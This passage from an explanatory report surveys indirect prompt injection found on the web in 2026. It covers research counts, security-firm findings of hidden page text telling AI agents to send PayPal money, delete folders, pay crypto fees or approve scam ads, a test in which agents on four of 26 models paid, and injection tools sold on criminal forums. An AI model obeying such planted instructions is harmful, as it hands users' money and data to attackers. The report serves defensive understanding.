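| Make the AI produce nonsense | 8,469 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 |
| Run a harmful command | 157 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to steal data sought only the model's standing instructions. Site operators had written most of the planted text, often to keep AI companies from collecting their pages. Khodayari and colleagues tested whether such text works by having 13 models summarise pages containing it, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the planted instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text. The rate was 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

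Both searches probably miss the more skilful attempts. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 phrases, and David C warns that an attacker can reword a command in endless ways to avoid such a list. The EchoLeak email was worded like office mail, and the title that fooled Cline's agent looked like an error message. Neither would have been on the open web before the attack, because the email went to a private mailbox and the title was new.

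### Attempts with a criminal purpose

The security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* in the same week that Google published its findings. It describes ten live sites. One contained instructions for visiting agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained instructions to delete what may have been a backup folder. Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but documents no agent that followed the instructions.

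Some of the ten may not be attacks. A page that asks for an API key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the term used in hacking contests for the string players have to find. Another site tells the AI to write a poem about corn. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Sewani sees signs of organised tools in the wording that several sites share. But 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, most of them harmless, so unconnected people may be copying the same phrases.

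*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a clearer case of criminal intent. A page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The scammers used tiny text, several languages and various encodings, and labelled each method in the page's code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad checker.

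Unit 42 gives 12 further examples. One is a site with the same $5,000 PayPal request that Sewani found, so the two companies' counts overlap. Unit 42 rates severity by what the instruction's author intended, not by what happened, so a one-line comment telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if it is unlikely to work.

The security company Zscaler ran the best test of whether an attack made money. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a site that claimed to offer a Python library. Hidden text on the site told AI agents to pay a small licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. Zscaler gave a test agent the means to pay and ran it with 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them. Ether payments are public, so the researchers could also check the attacker's account. It had received some money, but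 no payment of the amount requested.

These reports document attempts but identify no victims. Victims may have gone unnoticed, since a hijacked agent leaves little evidence and a company might never learn why its data leaked. Cline's stolen token is the best-supported case of real harm that probably began with planted text.

### Tools for sale

Since the spring, security companies have also reported growing interest on criminal forums. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that sellers are developing and advertising tools for indirect injection. According to Cybersecurity Dive, these tools cost $150 a month and hide commands in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. The advertisements suggest that sellers expect buyers, but they don't show that the tools work or that anyone has used them successfully.

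Another company, Bitsight, followed 16 forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to connect agents to tools) rose by 67%. The figure combines all three subjects, so interest in injection alone may have grown much less. Many forum members also want agents to carry out attacks for them, which doesn't require hijacking someone else's agent.

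The largest numbers concern downloadable skills like those on ClawHub. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 of them. During the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000. These figures count harmful files in public collections and don't measure how many users were infected. The attack is closer to conventional malware because the attacker has to persuade someone to install the skill.
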